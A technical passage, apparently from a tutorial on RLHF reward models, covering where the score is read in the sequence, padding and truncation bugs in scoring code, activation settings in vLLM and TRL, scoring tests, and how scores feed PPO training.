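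Adding up values from every token is correct when the loss contains the sum, as in DPO. The log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so DPO's implicit score is also a sum over tokens, and DPO trains that sum directly. Huang and colleagues trained DPO models on the same comparisons, in the same order, as their reward models. The implicit scores had lower validation accuracy than the reward models at all three model sizes. They suspect three possible causes: DPO's loss applies to all tokens while the reward model's applies only to the EOS token, DPO has an extra parameter $\beta$, and changing many token probabilities at once is difficult. Their experiment does not separate these causes.

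### Which token counts as the last

The last token can be the final word or punctuation mark of the response, the EOS token after it, or a special token that developers add for scoring. All of these can draw on the whole response. The documentation for Hugging Face's Llama classifier says only that it uses the last token. In the forum thread *When training Llama for sequence classification*, a user asked whether the last token should be an EOS token. The reply was that the class is a generic module and Llama was not trained for it, so the user could choose whether to use one.

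One advantage of the last content token is that its embedding, the vector that represents the token at the model's input, has been extensively pre-trained. In *You Only Judge Once*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) use this position in a reward model for text, images and video. They put up to four responses to a prompt into one sequence, with a separator after each, and read each response's score at the token just before its separator. Because attention is causal, a response's score can depend on earlier responses but not on later ones, so they shuffle the order during training to prevent a bias towards particular positions.

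A drawback of reading the score at the last content token is that the hidden state there cannot reflect whether the response ended at that point. Suppose one response ends after its second sentence, while another has the same two sentences but is cut off there by the length limit. A model that reads the score at the last content token gives both the same score.

The EOS token distinguishes finished responses from unfinished ones, because only finished responses have it. Reading the score there also gives the reward head a more uniform input, since the token at that position is always the same. But a response with no EOS token has no defined score, so Huang and colleagues assign unfinished summaries a fixed score of −1.

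An EOS token can also be a poor place to read the score if the language model has had little training on it. *Everyone Deserves A Reward* (2023) compared the positions by fine-tuning the original LLaMA 7B on preference data. Scores read at the last content token were clearly more accurate than scores read at the EOS token. The paper attributes this to LLaMA's pre-training, which included no EOS token, and says that fewer than 200,000 preference examples were too few to learn a good representation of it. If that is right, the gap should be smaller for a reward model that starts from a chat model, because supervised fine-tuning normally teaches the model to end its responses with an EOS token. The paper did not test this.

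Developers can also reserve a token for the score. Huang and colleagues cite a talk in which Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, mentioned that the company's newer GPT systems read the reward at a special reward token. Scoring code can append this token to any response, including one that was cut off, and the model uses it for nothing else. But its embedding isn't pre-trained, so the problem that *Everyone Deserves A Reward* describes could be worse here unless preference data is plentiful.

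Any of these positions can work as long as training and scoring use the same one. Training fits the head to the hidden states at the chosen position, and hidden states elsewhere can be quite different. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) tested a similar mismatch by fitting a direction to the last-token hidden states of a set of texts, then using it to detect a concept in new texts. In every comparison, applying the direction to every token and keeping the largest result worked worse than applying it at the last token. The paper points out that hidden states at intermediate tokens have a different average and spread, so a direction fitted to them would be different.

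In Huang and colleagues' example, reading one token too early would give 0.24 instead of 0.65. An error of the same size on every response would not affect comparisons, but nothing in training makes the error constant. Such errors usually come from mishandling padding tokens or miscounting positions.

### Whether one position is enough

The last hidden state can draw on the whole response, but it is a single vector of a few thousand numbers, and it may not keep every detail that affects quality. The main alternative is mean pooling, which averages the hidden states over the response before applying the head. For a linear head,

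$$w \cdot \left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{LN}(h_t)\right] + b = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} s_t.$$

Mean pooling uses the same arithmetic as averaging the outputs in the table above, which gave a meaningless result. The difference is that mean pooling includes the average in the training loss, so every output receives $1/T$ of the gradient and training shapes all of them. Experiments have given conflicting results on whether this works better than reading one position.

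#### Averaging without retraining the language model

Averaging worked badly in *Representation-based Reward Modeling for Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Model* (Deng, Bai and colleagues, 2025). Their reward model leaves the language model, Llama 2 7B, unchanged. It applies a linear classifier, trained to separate safe from unsafe responses, to the hidden states of each layer and combines the results with learned weights. Deng and colleagues used it for best-of-N selection, which samples several responses to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. The prompts came from four safety benchmarks, and two separate safety classifiers, Llama Guard 2 and MD-Judge, measured how often the selected responses were toxic.

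Across the eight combinations of benchmark and classifier, the mean toxicity rate was 41% without selection, 25% when selecting by the last-token score and 40% when selecting by the score averaged across tokens. The averaged score did worse than the last-token score in seven of the eight combinations. The exception was the Do-Not-Answer benchmark with Llama Guard 2 as the classifier, where the averaged score gave 21.5% and the last-token score gave 22.1%. On Salad-Bench, selecting by the averaged score was worse than not selecting. As measured by MD-Judge, it raised toxicity from 68.3% to 77.3%, while the last-token score lowered it to 43.4%.

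Deng and colleagues suggest that the average includes too much irrelevant information. The experiment also put averaging at a disadvantage because the language model's weights were frozen, so its earlier hidden states could not adapt. The result is good evidence that an ordinary language model's last hidden state is a better source of a safety signal than the average, but much weaker evidence about reward models whose layers train along with the head.

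#### Averaging with fine-tuning

When the language model's layers are also trained, the last token and mean pooling can perform almost equally well. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model, Molmo2-4B, on 73,000 preference examples and changed only how it represented each response. Average accuracy over six benchmarks was 64.8% with the last token and 64.6% with mean pooling. One of those benchmarks has only 240 items, so three different answers on it could move the average by 0.2 points. Combining the first and last tokens was somewhat worse, at 62.7% to 63.4% depending on the method. Changing the activation function in the reward head made a larger difference, with averages from 60.5% to 64.8%.

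Yang and colleagues say the last token's lead is consistent with causal attention, but its lead over mean pooling is so small that the result is weak support for that explanation. Causal attention explains why the last token can work, but not why averaging over all positions, including the last, would fail in a model trained with averaging.

In *AdaJudge*, Miao, Liang and Du (2026) compared pooling methods on three language models. They trained each model on about 40,500 human-labelled pairs, using the same type of reward head and changing only the pooling. They measured pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the better response gets the higher score, on two benchmarks. RM-Bench covers chat, mathematics, code and safety at three levels of difficulty, and JudgeBench covers knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding.

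| Model and pooling | RM-Bench, overall | RM-Bench, safety | RM-Bench, hard pairs | JudgeBench, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini, last token | 58.0 | 70.8 | 34.7 | 55.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, mean | 54.7 | 64.4 | 29.4 | 55.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, last token | 67.6 | 80.8 | 35.0 | 62.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, mean | 69.4 | 85.8 | 41.4 | 64.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, last token | 67.3 | 79.9 | 34.8 | 63.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, mean | 67.3 | 82.6 | 43.6 | 63.4 |

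On RM-Bench, reading the score at the last token works better than mean pooling for Phi but worse for the smaller Qwen model. The two methods tie overall for the larger one, Qwen3-8B, although mean pooling scores 8.8 points higher on the hard pairs and 7.1 points lower on the easy ones. Even with that gain, its accuracy on the hard pairs is below the 50% expected from guessing.

Miao and colleagues expected the best method to depend on the task. In mathematics the decisive evidence is often the final answer, which should favour the last token, while safety problems can occur anywhere in a response, which should favour the mean. The safety results for the two Qwen models fit this expectation, but for Phi the last token leads by 6.4 points. In mathematics, the last token leads by 4.4 points for Phi, but the two methods differ by at most 0.6 points for the Qwen models.

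In a second experiment, the expected pattern reversed when Miao and colleagues added three small transformer layers on top of Qwen3-4B before pooling. The last token did better on safety (84.7% against 77.0%) and the mean did better on mathematics (68.0% against 65.0%). The researchers suggest that the added layers spread information about local reasoning errors across the sequence, where the mean can capture it. Even if they are right, the rule is not a reliable guide for choosing a pooling method, because it fails for one of three models and reverses when the architecture changes.

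Other fine-tuning experiments are just as mixed. In *Everyone Deserves A Reward*, the last content token beat mean pooling and max pooling in every comparison. Max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each dimension, did worst. In the text-classification experiment, mean pooling was slightly ahead on the task with five categories (0.864 against 0.853) and slightly behind on the one with fourteen (0.851 against 0.866). Fine-tuning makes mean pooling workable in most of these cases, but no method is consistently best.

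#### Averaging near the end, and learned mixtures

A compromise is to average only the last few positions, each of which can draw on nearly the whole response. *IntelliAsk* (2026), which trains a reward model for research questions, pools the last 50 output tokens. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) uses a simple regression on the hidden states of Qwen3-4B to predict how well a response will do. The correlation between prediction and outcome was 0.822 with the last 5 tokens, 0.834 with the last 10 and 0.833 with the last 15, so the exact window hardly matters in that range. The comparison did not include the last token alone.

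Miao and colleagues' own proposal is to let the model choose. AdaJudge computes one score from the last token, one from the mean and one from attention pooling, a weighted average whose weights the model learns. A small network looks at these representations and the prompt, and assigns each score a weight $\pi$:

$$r = \pi_{\text{last}}\, s_{\text{last}} + \pi_{\text{mean}}\, s_{\text{mean}} + \pi_{\text{attn}}\, s_{\text{attn}}.$$

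With the added transformer layers, AdaJudge beat both simple methods overall on every model. It reached 71.1% on RM-Bench with Qwen3-8B, where both simple methods scored 67.3%.

The mixture accounts for only part of the improvement. On Qwen3-4B without the added layers, it scored 69.8% on RM-Bench, barely above mean pooling at 69.4%, and 62.6% on JudgeBench, below mean pooling at 64.0%. With the added layers, it scored 70.8% on RM-Bench and 66.0% on JudgeBench, each about a point higher than attention pooling alone. Differences this small could be partly noise, since Miao and colleagues report only one result per configuration.

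The last token received a relatively small share of the learned weight in every domain. Mathematics and code relied more on attention pooling, and safety more on the mean. Miao and colleagues conclude that the last token alone is generally insufficient once the model can use richer evidence from other positions. But the weights are weaker evidence against the last token than they seem. Attention pooling can itself concentrate on the last token, and each score comes from a separate head, so a small weight on a score that varies widely can still change the ranking.

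AdaJudge also adds parameters to the model and computation to every score, while last-token reading uses only the hidden state the model has already computed. Miao and colleagues tested models of up to 8 billion parameters and leave open whether larger ones would benefit. They suspect that small models have the most trouble compressing a whole response into one vector. If so, the advantage of pooling should shrink as reward models grow.

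## How code finds the right token, and the errors that give wrong scores

Scoring code reads the score at the response's last token, so it has to find where the response ends. For a single response, that is the last position. But developers usually score responses in batches and add padding tokens to make them equally long, so the last position in a row may hold padding. If the code picks the wrong position, it doesn't crash but returns a number that looks like any other score.

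### Why batches contain padding

A GPU processes a batch as a rectangular array, so every row must be the same length. Code fills the shorter rows with padding tokens and gives the model an attention mask, an array of ones and zeros that marks the positions attention should ignore. Huang and colleagues padded every row of their reward-training data to 638 tokens, although the median preferred summary was 32 tokens long.

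Generation needs the padding on the left, because a language model picks each new token from the hidden state at the last position. If padding followed a short prompt, the model would pick the first token of its response from the hidden state at a padding token. The tokenizer in Hugging Face's Transformers library pads on the right by default, which is wrong for batched generation, so a contributor, ManasVardhan, changed the library's pipeline to switch to left padding.

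Reward training usually pads on the right. This is safer in a causal model because real tokens cannot attend to anything after them, so the padding does not affect their hidden states even if the attention mask is missing. Left padding comes before every real token and affects all of them if there is no mask. Hugging Face's *Add warning for missing attention mask when pad tokens are detected* added this warning to many of the library's models.

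Left padding also shifts positions. Some models add a learned vector for each absolute position, so two padding tokens on the left give the first real token the vector meant for the third. For this reason, Hugging Face advises right padding for BioGPT, a language model for biomedical text. In the forum thread *BioGPT error with right padding*, a user who followed that advice got a warning that right padding could spoil the generated text. Code can avoid the conflict by numbering positions from the mask. A 2024 script by vwxyzjn, the GitHub account that hosts Huang and colleagues' code, numbers the row PAD PAD 17 8 42 EOS as 0 0 0 1 2 3, so the first real token is at position 0 whichever side the padding is on.

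In RLHF with PPO, the rows that the reward model scores can have padding on both sides. Huang and colleagues padded the prompts on the left to 512 tokens, generated 53 more tokens, and replaced everything after the EOS token with padding. The reward model then scored these 565-token rows, although it had been trained on rows padded only on the right.

### Three rules for finding the last token

Suppose that a prompt consists of the tokens 17 and 8, and the response is 42 followed by EOS. Scoring code can use any of three rules to find the last token. In Python, with positions counted from 0, they are:

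```
first-padding rule:  i = tokens.index(PAD) - 1  if PAD in tokens  else  len(tokens) - 1
counting rule:       i = sum(t != PAD for t in tokens) - 1
rightmost rule:      i = max(p for p, t in enumerate(tokens) if t != PAD)
```

The table shows which token each rule selects when the code pads a row to match a longer one in the batch. The correct token is always EOS.

| Row | First-padding rule | Counting rule | Rightmost rule |
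|---|---|---|---|
| 17 8 42 EOS PAD PAD | EOS | EOS | EOS |
| PAD PAD 17 8 42 EOS | EOS | **8** | EOS |
| PAD PAD 17 8 42 EOS PAD | **PAD** | **8** | EOS |

With left padding, there are still four real tokens, so the counting rule selects position 3, which now holds token 8. That token belongs to the prompt, so any other two-token response to this prompt in the same batch would get the same score.

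With left padding, the counting rule reads the score too early by the number of padding tokens. For example, a 100-token prompt and a 50-token response make a row of 150 tokens. If the longest row in the batch has 180 tokens, the code adds 30 padding tokens and reads the score 30 tokens before the end of the response. If the longest row has 220 tokens, the code adds 70 and reads the score at the 80th token of the prompt. A response's score therefore depends on which other responses are in its batch.

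The first-padding rule gets the left-padded row right only by luck. The first padding token is at position 0, so the rule gives −1, which is the index of the last element in Python. In a row padded on both sides, that element is padding, so the rule selects the wrong token. Huang and colleagues use this rule, but vwxyzjn's script applies it only to the part of the row after the prompt. If the first four tokens in the table's last row (PAD PAD 17 8) are the prompt section, the search covers 42 EOS PAD and correctly stops at EOS.

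### When padding and EOS are the same token

Many language models have no padding token of their own. The original Llama 2 marked padding with the number −1, as Hugging Face notes, and no token in a vocabulary has that number. A common workaround is to use the EOS token for padding as well. TRL's reward trainer does this automatically when the tokenizer doesn't define a padding token. The rules then cannot tell the real EOS token from filler:

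| Row | First-padding rule | Counting rule | Rightmost rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 8 42 EOS EOS EOS | 42 | 42 | 42 |
| EOS EOS 17 8 42 EOS | EOS | 17 | 42 |
| 17 8 EOS 42 61 EOS EOS EOS | 8 | 42 | 61 |

In the first two rows, the rightmost rule always selects 42, the last content token. This is a reasonable place to read the score if training also read it there. A user in *When training Llama for sequence classification* pointed out that with this setup, adding an EOS token to the text doesn't change which token the classifier uses. But if a developer trained the head on EOS tokens with a separate padding token and later scores responses with EOS as the padding token, the code reads every score one token too early.

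The last row is a chat with two turns, each ending in EOS. The user's message is 17 8 and the reply is 42 61. The first-padding rule treats the EOS after the user's message as the start of the padding, so it reads the score at token 8. During reward training, the preferred and rejected replies to a message would then have equal scores, and the loss would stay at 0.69 however long training ran. The counting rule is off by one because it doesn't count the EOS between the turns, and each additional turn would move it one token further back.

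Huang and colleagues give a different reason not to use EOS as the padding token. Supervised fine-tuning normally excludes padding tokens from the loss, so it would exclude the real EOS tokens too, and the policy often doesn't learn to stop.

verl (2024), a reinforcement-learning library from ByteDance, finds the end of a response by looking for the first EOS token rather than for padding, and keeps everything up to and including that token. One example in its source code is the response 78 0 76 2 1 0 0, in which token 0 appears both in the text and as padding. With token 1 as EOS, the code keeps the first five tokens, including the 0 in the middle. If the developer lists both 1 and 2 as end tokens, it keeps only the first four. If a policy can end its turn with either of two tokens, both therefore need to be on the list, or the code may treat leftover text as part of the response.

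Other parts of verl do depend on the padding side. One function removes padding by counting the real tokens in a row and keeping that many from the right end. This works with left padding, which is verl's default, but on the right-padded row 17 8 42 EOS PAD PAD it would keep 42 EOS PAD PAD and lose the prompt.

### The fix in Transformers

Many reward models use the sequence-classification classes in Transformers, so an error in the library's rule for finding the final non-padding token can affect many projects at once. In early 2025, Rocketknight1 replaced this rule across most of the library in *Fix how we compute the final non-padding token for ForSequenceClassification models* (pull request #35911). The developer first corrected the rule for Google's Gemma, then extended the change to nearly all the other models with a sequence-classification class.

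In June 2026, *Fix left-padding token selection in `BioGptForSequenceClassification`* (Sun, #46782) replaced the old counting rule in BioGPT, the last decoder classification head to use it. With left padding, the head had "returned silently wrong logits and loss", so anyone who trained with left padding also fitted the head to the wrong tokens. The damage was probably limited, since BioGPT is an unusual choice for a reward model and its documentation recommends right padding, where the counting rule works. Projects that copied the old rule into their own code do not get the correction when they update the library.

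The code that Hugging Face (2025) now shares between models uses the rightmost rule. It multiplies each position, counting from 0, by 1 if the token is real and by 0 if it is padding, then picks the position with the largest product. For PAD PAD 17 8 42 EOS, the products are 0 0 2 3 4 5, so it picks position 5. For 17 8 42 EOS PAD PAD, they are 0 1 2 3 0 0, so it picks position 3.

This code can still pick the wrong token because it ignores the attention mask and finds padding by comparing each token with the padding token in the model's configuration. If a developer adds a new padding token to the tokenizer but doesn't update the configuration, the code treats padding as text. With right padding, it then scores the longest response in each batch correctly but reads the scores of all the others at a padding token. If the configuration has no padding token, the code rejects batches of more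 than one row, which makes the problem visible. When a program passes in embedding vectors instead of tokens, the code can't detect padding, so it reads the last position and logs a warning.

Updating the library can also change a reward model's scores without any retraining, if the old and new versions select different tokens. When scores differ between versions, it helps to check for this before looking for a cause in the model.

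### Cut-off and unfinished responses

Finding the last token of a row does not help if the row is missing the end of the response. Models and servers have a maximum input length, and software differs in what it removes when a conversation exceeds it. If the limit for the toy sequence is three tokens, verl's options give these results:

| Setting | Tokens kept |
|---|---|
| right | 17 8 42 |
| left | 8 42 EOS |
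| middle | 17 42 EOS |
| error | none; the program stops |

Truncating on the right is the most harmful for a reward model because it removes the end of the response, so the head computes the score from the output at a mid-sentence token. Truncating on the left keeps the end but may remove the question, and a comment in verl's code says it "may not be reasonable". By default, verl stops with an error instead of truncating. vLLM, an open-source program for running language models on servers, also lets the user choose which side to truncate, according to vLLM's *Classification Usages*.

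Huang and colleagues shorten only the prompt, before attaching the response. If a Reddit post makes the prompt longer than 512 tokens, they remove the post's last paragraph. In one example, this shortened the prompt from 519 tokens to 449. This removes more text than necessary, but the prompt still ends at a paragraph break and the response stays intact.

A response can also lack an EOS token because the policy reached its length limit before producing one. Huang and colleagues give such responses a fixed score of −1, which they call the EOS trick, and they suspect that Stiennon and colleagues did the same. The trick pushes the policy to finish within the limit, as long as finished responses usually score above −1.

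TRL handles missing EOS tokens differently. Its PPO trainer, now in the library's experimental section, has a `missing_eos_penalty` setting that subtracts a fixed amount from the score instead of replacing it. Hugging Face recommends using this setting, but it is off by default.

The two methods can have opposite effects. In the summary that Huang and colleagues printed token by token, the output at "alone" was −1.83. If the length limit had cut the summary off there, replacement would have raised its score to −1, while a TRL penalty of 1 would have lowered it to −2.83. For an unfinished response whose last output is 3, replacement gives −1, but subtraction gives 2, which may be higher than the scores of many finished responses. Subtraction doesn't depend on the model's arbitrary zero point, but it keeps an output that training never fitted, so the penalty has to be large compared with the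 usual spread of scores.

Some training recipes penalise length gradually, so the reward starts to fall before a response reaches the limit. TRL includes a function for this. With a maximum of 100 tokens and a buffer of 20, a response of up to 80 tokens gets no penalty, one of 90 tokens gets −0.5 and one of more than 100 gets −1. This penalty depends only on length, so it does not show whether a response finished or was cut off.

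If the policy never learned to stop, nearly every response will lack an EOS token. The fixed-score method would give those responses the same score of −1, so the policy would learn nothing from them about quality. TRL logs the number of EOS tokens generated during PPO. A count near zero early in training suggests a problem with fine-tuning or padding, and probably not with the reward model.

### Text formatted differently from the training data

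A chat template is the script that inserts the special tokens chat models use to mark the start and end of each turn. A reward model has to score conversations in the format it was trained on, because the template affects every hidden state and often determines which token comes last.

Several vLLM settings can change the format. `add_generation_prompt` appends the tokens that open the assistant's next turn. This is useful for generating a reply, but in scoring it makes the last token of the row part of an empty new turn. `continue_final_message` leaves off the EOS token so that a model can continue an existing message. Both are off by default, but a developer who reuses generation code may well have switched one on.

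Special tokens can also appear twice. Many models take input that starts with a beginning-of-sequence token. By default, vLLM adds this token to plain text but not to chat messages, because most chat templates already include it. If a program applies the template itself and sends the result as plain text, the model may receive two of them. Setting `add_special_tokens` to false prevents this.

Spaces affect tokenization even without a chat template. Tokenizers often treat a word with a space before it as a different token from the same word without one. Huang and colleagues' prompts end in "TL;DR:" with no space after the colon, and every summary begins with a space. A program that strips this leading space would change the summary's first token.

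These differences are probably not equally serious. With a second beginning-of-sequence token, the code still reads the score at the right token, and the score may barely change. A new last token, however, makes the code read an output that the training loss never included. The surest check is to compare the token IDs that the scoring program sends to the model with those from the training code for the same conversation. They should be identical apart from padding.

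### Activation functions applied to the score

Even when the head computes the right score, software can change it afterwards. Most classifiers need probabilities, so classification software often applies a softmax or a sigmoid to the outputs. A softmax divides the exponential of each output by the sum of all the exponentials. With only one output, the sum has a single term:

$$\mathrm{softmax}(r) = \frac{e^r}{e^r} = 1.$$

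Every response then scores exactly 1, however good or bad it is. The policy gets no information about quality, and best-of-N selection becomes arbitrary.

A sigmoid, the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model, is harder to notice because it preserves the order of the scores. It turns Huang and colleagues' scores of 2.87 for the PPO summary and −1.66 for the reference into 0.947 and 0.160. The gap shrinks from 4.53 to 0.79, and treating the new numbers as raw scores gives a predicted preference of 69% instead of 98.9%. The distortion is greatest for high scores, with 8 and 10 becoming 0.9997 and 0.99995. If a program stores the results in bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, every score above about 6.2 becomes exactly 1.

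The user who started the forum thread *PPO using TRL* asked why developers don't apply the logarithm of the sigmoid to the reward, since the reward model's loss contains that function. The loss applies it to the difference between two scores, where the arbitrary zero point cancels. Applied to a single score, the function compresses score differences more for some prompts than for others, depending on where the zero point is. For the two summaries above, it gives −0.05 and −1.83, a gap of 1.78. Adding 5 to both raw scores would reduce that gap to about 0.03 without changing the predicted preference between the summaries.

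Changes in vLLM have made this error easier to make. In an older version of vLLM's *Pooling Models* documentation, softmax was on for classification and off for reward modelling, so choosing the reward task was enough to get raw scores. vLLM's *Reward Usages* now tells users to run scalar reward models through the classification task, where `use_activation` is usually on by default. The example for a Skywork reward model doesn't mention this setting. A developer who wants raw scores should explicitly set it to false.

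vLLM has also renamed the setting. Version 0.10.2 called it `activation`. Version 0.14.0 used `use_activation` and still accepted the old name with a deprecation warning, but the current documentation lists `activation` as removed. Ding's *Reward Loop*, verl's guide to computing rewards (last updated in February 2026), shows code that sends `activation: False` to a vLLM server. The code is right to try to turn the activation off, and it may have changed since. But if a newer server ignores the old name, it will apply its default activation without any error.

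The vLLM server returns the result in a field called `probs`, even when the result is a raw score. Values below 0 or above 1 show that the last step was not a softmax or sigmoid. If hundreds of varied responses all score between 0 and 1, the last step was likely a sigmoid, and if they all score exactly 1, it was almost certainly a softmax. vLLM can also subtract a mean from the score and divide by a standard deviation before applying the activation. The mean and standard deviation come from the server's configuration, so a developer who switches to another reward model needs to check that the old values are gone.

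### Tests for scoring code

The most direct test is to print the selected position for a few rows, convert the token there back into text, and check that it is the token used in training. The rows should include a short response in a batch with a long one, a conversation with several turns, and a response without EOS.

The next test is to score one response alone and then in a padded batch. The script by vwxyzjn does this with four reference summaries and Huang and colleagues' 1-billion-parameter reward model. It scores the summaries with all the padding on the right, then with the prompts padded on the left and the responses on the right, and then scores the first two again in a batch of two. Each summary should get nearly the same score every time.

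The scores may not match exactly, because changing the shape of an array can change how a GPU rounds its calculations. For their 6.9-billion-parameter model, Huang and colleagues measured an average difference of −0.000544 between left and right padding, which is negligible compared with the scores' standard deviation of about 1.9. Positive and negative differences can cancel in an average, so a test should also check the largest difference for any single response. In bfloat16, scores between 2 and 4 can only change in steps of about 0.016, so a difference of a step or two is probably rounding, but a difference of half a point needs another explanation.

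A score read from the right token can still differ between a padded batch and a single run. A user's 2026 *Bug Report* on Google's Gemma 4 describes prompts that produced different text in left-padded batches than when run alone. Its script measures the largest change in the model's outputs and records whether the most probable next token changed. The same test works for a reward model if it compares scores instead of next-token outputs. If the token position is right but the score still changes, the attention mask and position numbers are the first things to check.

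A batch test cannot detect an error that affects both runs equally, such as the wrong template or an unwanted sigmoid. To catch these, a developer can score two very different responses to the same prompt, such as a correct answer and a string of random words. Equal scores suggest the code is reading the score from a prompt token or applying a softmax. The developer should then run the same conversation through the training code and the deployed server. The raw scores should agree to within rounding.

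Finally, the complete scoring program should reproduce the reward model's known accuracy on a few hundred held-out preference pairs. Huang and colleagues' 6.9-billion-parameter model has an accuracy of about 69%, so a result near 50% would suggest a serious fault. This test will miss a sigmoid applied to the scores, because a sigmoid doesn't change their order, and it can miss small formatting errors. It is still worth running after every library update, since it can reveal a fault even when no one knows which component has changed.

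## How the score is used to train a policy and to pick responses

Developers use a reward model's score either to change the policy's parameters or to choose among finished responses. Training the policy is more complicated because the policy generates a response one token at a time, while the reward model gives a single number for the whole response.

### The objective

RLHF trains the policy $\pi$ to maximise

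$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right),$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is again the starting model. The KL divergence is the average of $\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ over the responses that the policy writes. It is zero when the two models are identical and grows as the policy favours text that the starting model finds improbable. Huang and colleagues set $\beta$, the strength of the penalty, to 0.05. Without this penalty, the policy is freer to drift towards text that scores well but that people don't like.

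Because log-probabilities add up over tokens, the penalty splits into one term per token. PPO gives token $t$ of a response with $T$ tokens the reward

$$R_t = -\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} + \begin{cases} r(x,y) & \text{if } t = T \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

### One response, from generation to update

Suppose the prompt is a post by someone locked out of their flat, and the policy writes the summary "Lost my keys" followed by EOS. The reward model scores it 1.50, and $\beta$ is 0.1. All the numbers in this example are invented.

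| Token | Policy's probability | Starting model's probability | Reward | Return | Predicted value | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost | 0.40 | 0.20 | −0.07 | 1.43 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| my | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| keys | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.07 | 1.50 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| EOS | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1.43 | 1.43 | 1.60 | −0.17 |

The policy is twice as likely as the starting model to write "Lost", so that token's reward is $-0.1 \times \ln 2 \approx -0.07$. It is half as likely to write "keys", so that token's reward is about 0.07. A single token's penalty can be positive or negative, although the KL divergence is never negative. The EOS token's reward is the score minus its own penalty.

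A token's return is the sum of the rewards from that token to the end of the response. Developers often discount later rewards in other kinds of reinforcement learning. Lambert notes that they almost never do so in RLHF, because the score judges the whole response and there is no principled reason to give early tokens less weight.

A value model predicts each token's return from the text before it, and the advantage is the return minus this prediction. The token "keys" has the largest advantage, because the value model predicted 0.80 and the return was 1.50. EOS has a negative advantage, because the value model predicted 1.60 after "Lost my keys" and the return from stopping there was slightly lower.

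The training step then makes tokens with positive advantages more probable and tokens with negative ones less probable, in proportion to the advantage. The score acts only as a multiplier in this step. No gradient passes through the reward model, whose weights stay fixed.

PPO also limits how far one batch can move the policy. With the usual setting of 0.2, "keys" stops contributing to the update once its probability has risen by 20%, from 0.30 to 0.36, and EOS stops once its probability has fallen by 20%, from 0.80 to 0.64. This limit compares the policy with the version that wrote the batch, while the KL penalty compares it with the starting model. Huang and colleagues make four passes over each batch of 512 responses. According to Lambert, many developers take only one gradient step per batch, in which case the limit never applies and the KL penalty is the main restraint on the policy.

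### The value model and where it starts

If a policy's responses to a prompt usually score 3, a response that scores 1.50 is poor, but training on the raw score would still make it more probable because the score is positive. Subtracting the expected return makes the value negative, so the update makes the response less probable. In theory, the subtraction doesn't change the average update, but it makes each update much less noisy.

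A value model needs a scalar output at every token, and a reward model already has the right architecture. Ouyang and colleagues initialized their value model from the reward model, which Lambert describes as the standard choice. Huang and colleagues do the same and say it can greatly improve the policy's first gradients.

The drawback is that reward training fits only the output at the last token. In the summary that Huang and colleagues printed token by token, the output was −4.87 after the first token, 0.24 just before EOS and 0.65 at EOS. If a new value model made the same predictions and there were no KL terms, the second token would have an advantage of 0.65 + 4.87 = 5.52 and EOS only 0.65 − 0.24 = 0.41, so the early tokens would get a large advantage whatever they were.

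Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, found this bias when training a model to write long chains of reasoning for mathematics problems. Advantages were higher for earlier tokens, the responses became much shorter as training started, and accuracy fell. The reward came from a program that checked answers and was unlikely to favour short ones, so Yuan and colleagues blamed the value model. They fixed the problem by freezing the policy and training the value model on its responses until the predictions were accurate, then starting PPO.

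They also changed how the reward reaches early tokens. The advantages in the table above use the full return, but PPO usually blends it with the value model's later predictions, using a parameter $\lambda$, typically 0.95. At 0.95, the final reward reaches a token 100 positions earlier with a weight of $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%. Yuan and colleagues kept 0.95 for the policy but set $\lambda = 1$ when training the value model, so the reward reached every token in full. With both changes, the score on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination rose from 5.6 to 49.0.

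*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) had found that the value model's starting point hardly mattered. It calls the reward model a "less-than-perfect" choice, but starting from the reward model or from the supervised fine-tuned model led to similar results, differing only in stability early on. Response length may explain the disagreement. In a short reply, the value model has few positions to correct and the final reward reaches all of them, while a chain of reasoning can run to thousands of tokens.

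### How the scale of the scores interacts with β

The best policy depends on the scores only through the factor $\exp(r/\beta)$ from the derivation of DPO, so doubling every score has the same effect as halving $\beta$. If repeated training on the same pairs inflates a reward model's scores, the KL penalty therefore becomes weaker relative to the reward, even if $\beta$ stays the same.

For the same reason, the effect of a given $\beta$ depends on the spread of the scores. Huang and colleagues used 0.05 at every model size, but the scores of their 6.9-billion-parameter reward model had a standard deviation of 1.91, compared with 1.36 for the 2.8-billion-parameter one. Relative to the spread of the scores, the penalty was therefore about 30% weaker with the larger model.

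In practice, the policy never gets close to this optimum. Huang and colleagues' reward model scored one PPO summary 4.53 points above the human-written reference. With $\beta = 0.05$, the optimal policy would multiply the summary's probability relative to the human-written one by $e^{91}$, or about $10^{39}$. The amount of training, as well as $\beta$, therefore limits how far the policy moves.

Developers often rescale rewards or advantages automatically. One method, whitening, subtracts the batch mean and divides by the batch standard deviation. PPO commonly whitens the advantages, which scales the score and KL terms by the same factor, so their balance doesn't change. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that the batch statistics can be noisy in small minibatches.

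Huang and colleagues also tested whitening the rewards. Their code subtracts the mean, divides by the standard deviation, and then adds the mean back. Policies trained this way wrote shorter summaries and won fewer comparisons, although at equal length they did about as well as the others. The summaries may be shorter because this procedure penalizes length. If the four tokens in the example above were the whole batch, the mean reward would be 0.36 and the standard deviation 0.62, so whitening would change the reward for "my" from 0 to $-0.36/0.62 + 0.36 \approx -0.22$. Most tokens have a reward near zero, so when the mean is positive and the standard deviation is below 1, each extra token typically receives a small penalty.

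### Comparing responses to the same prompt

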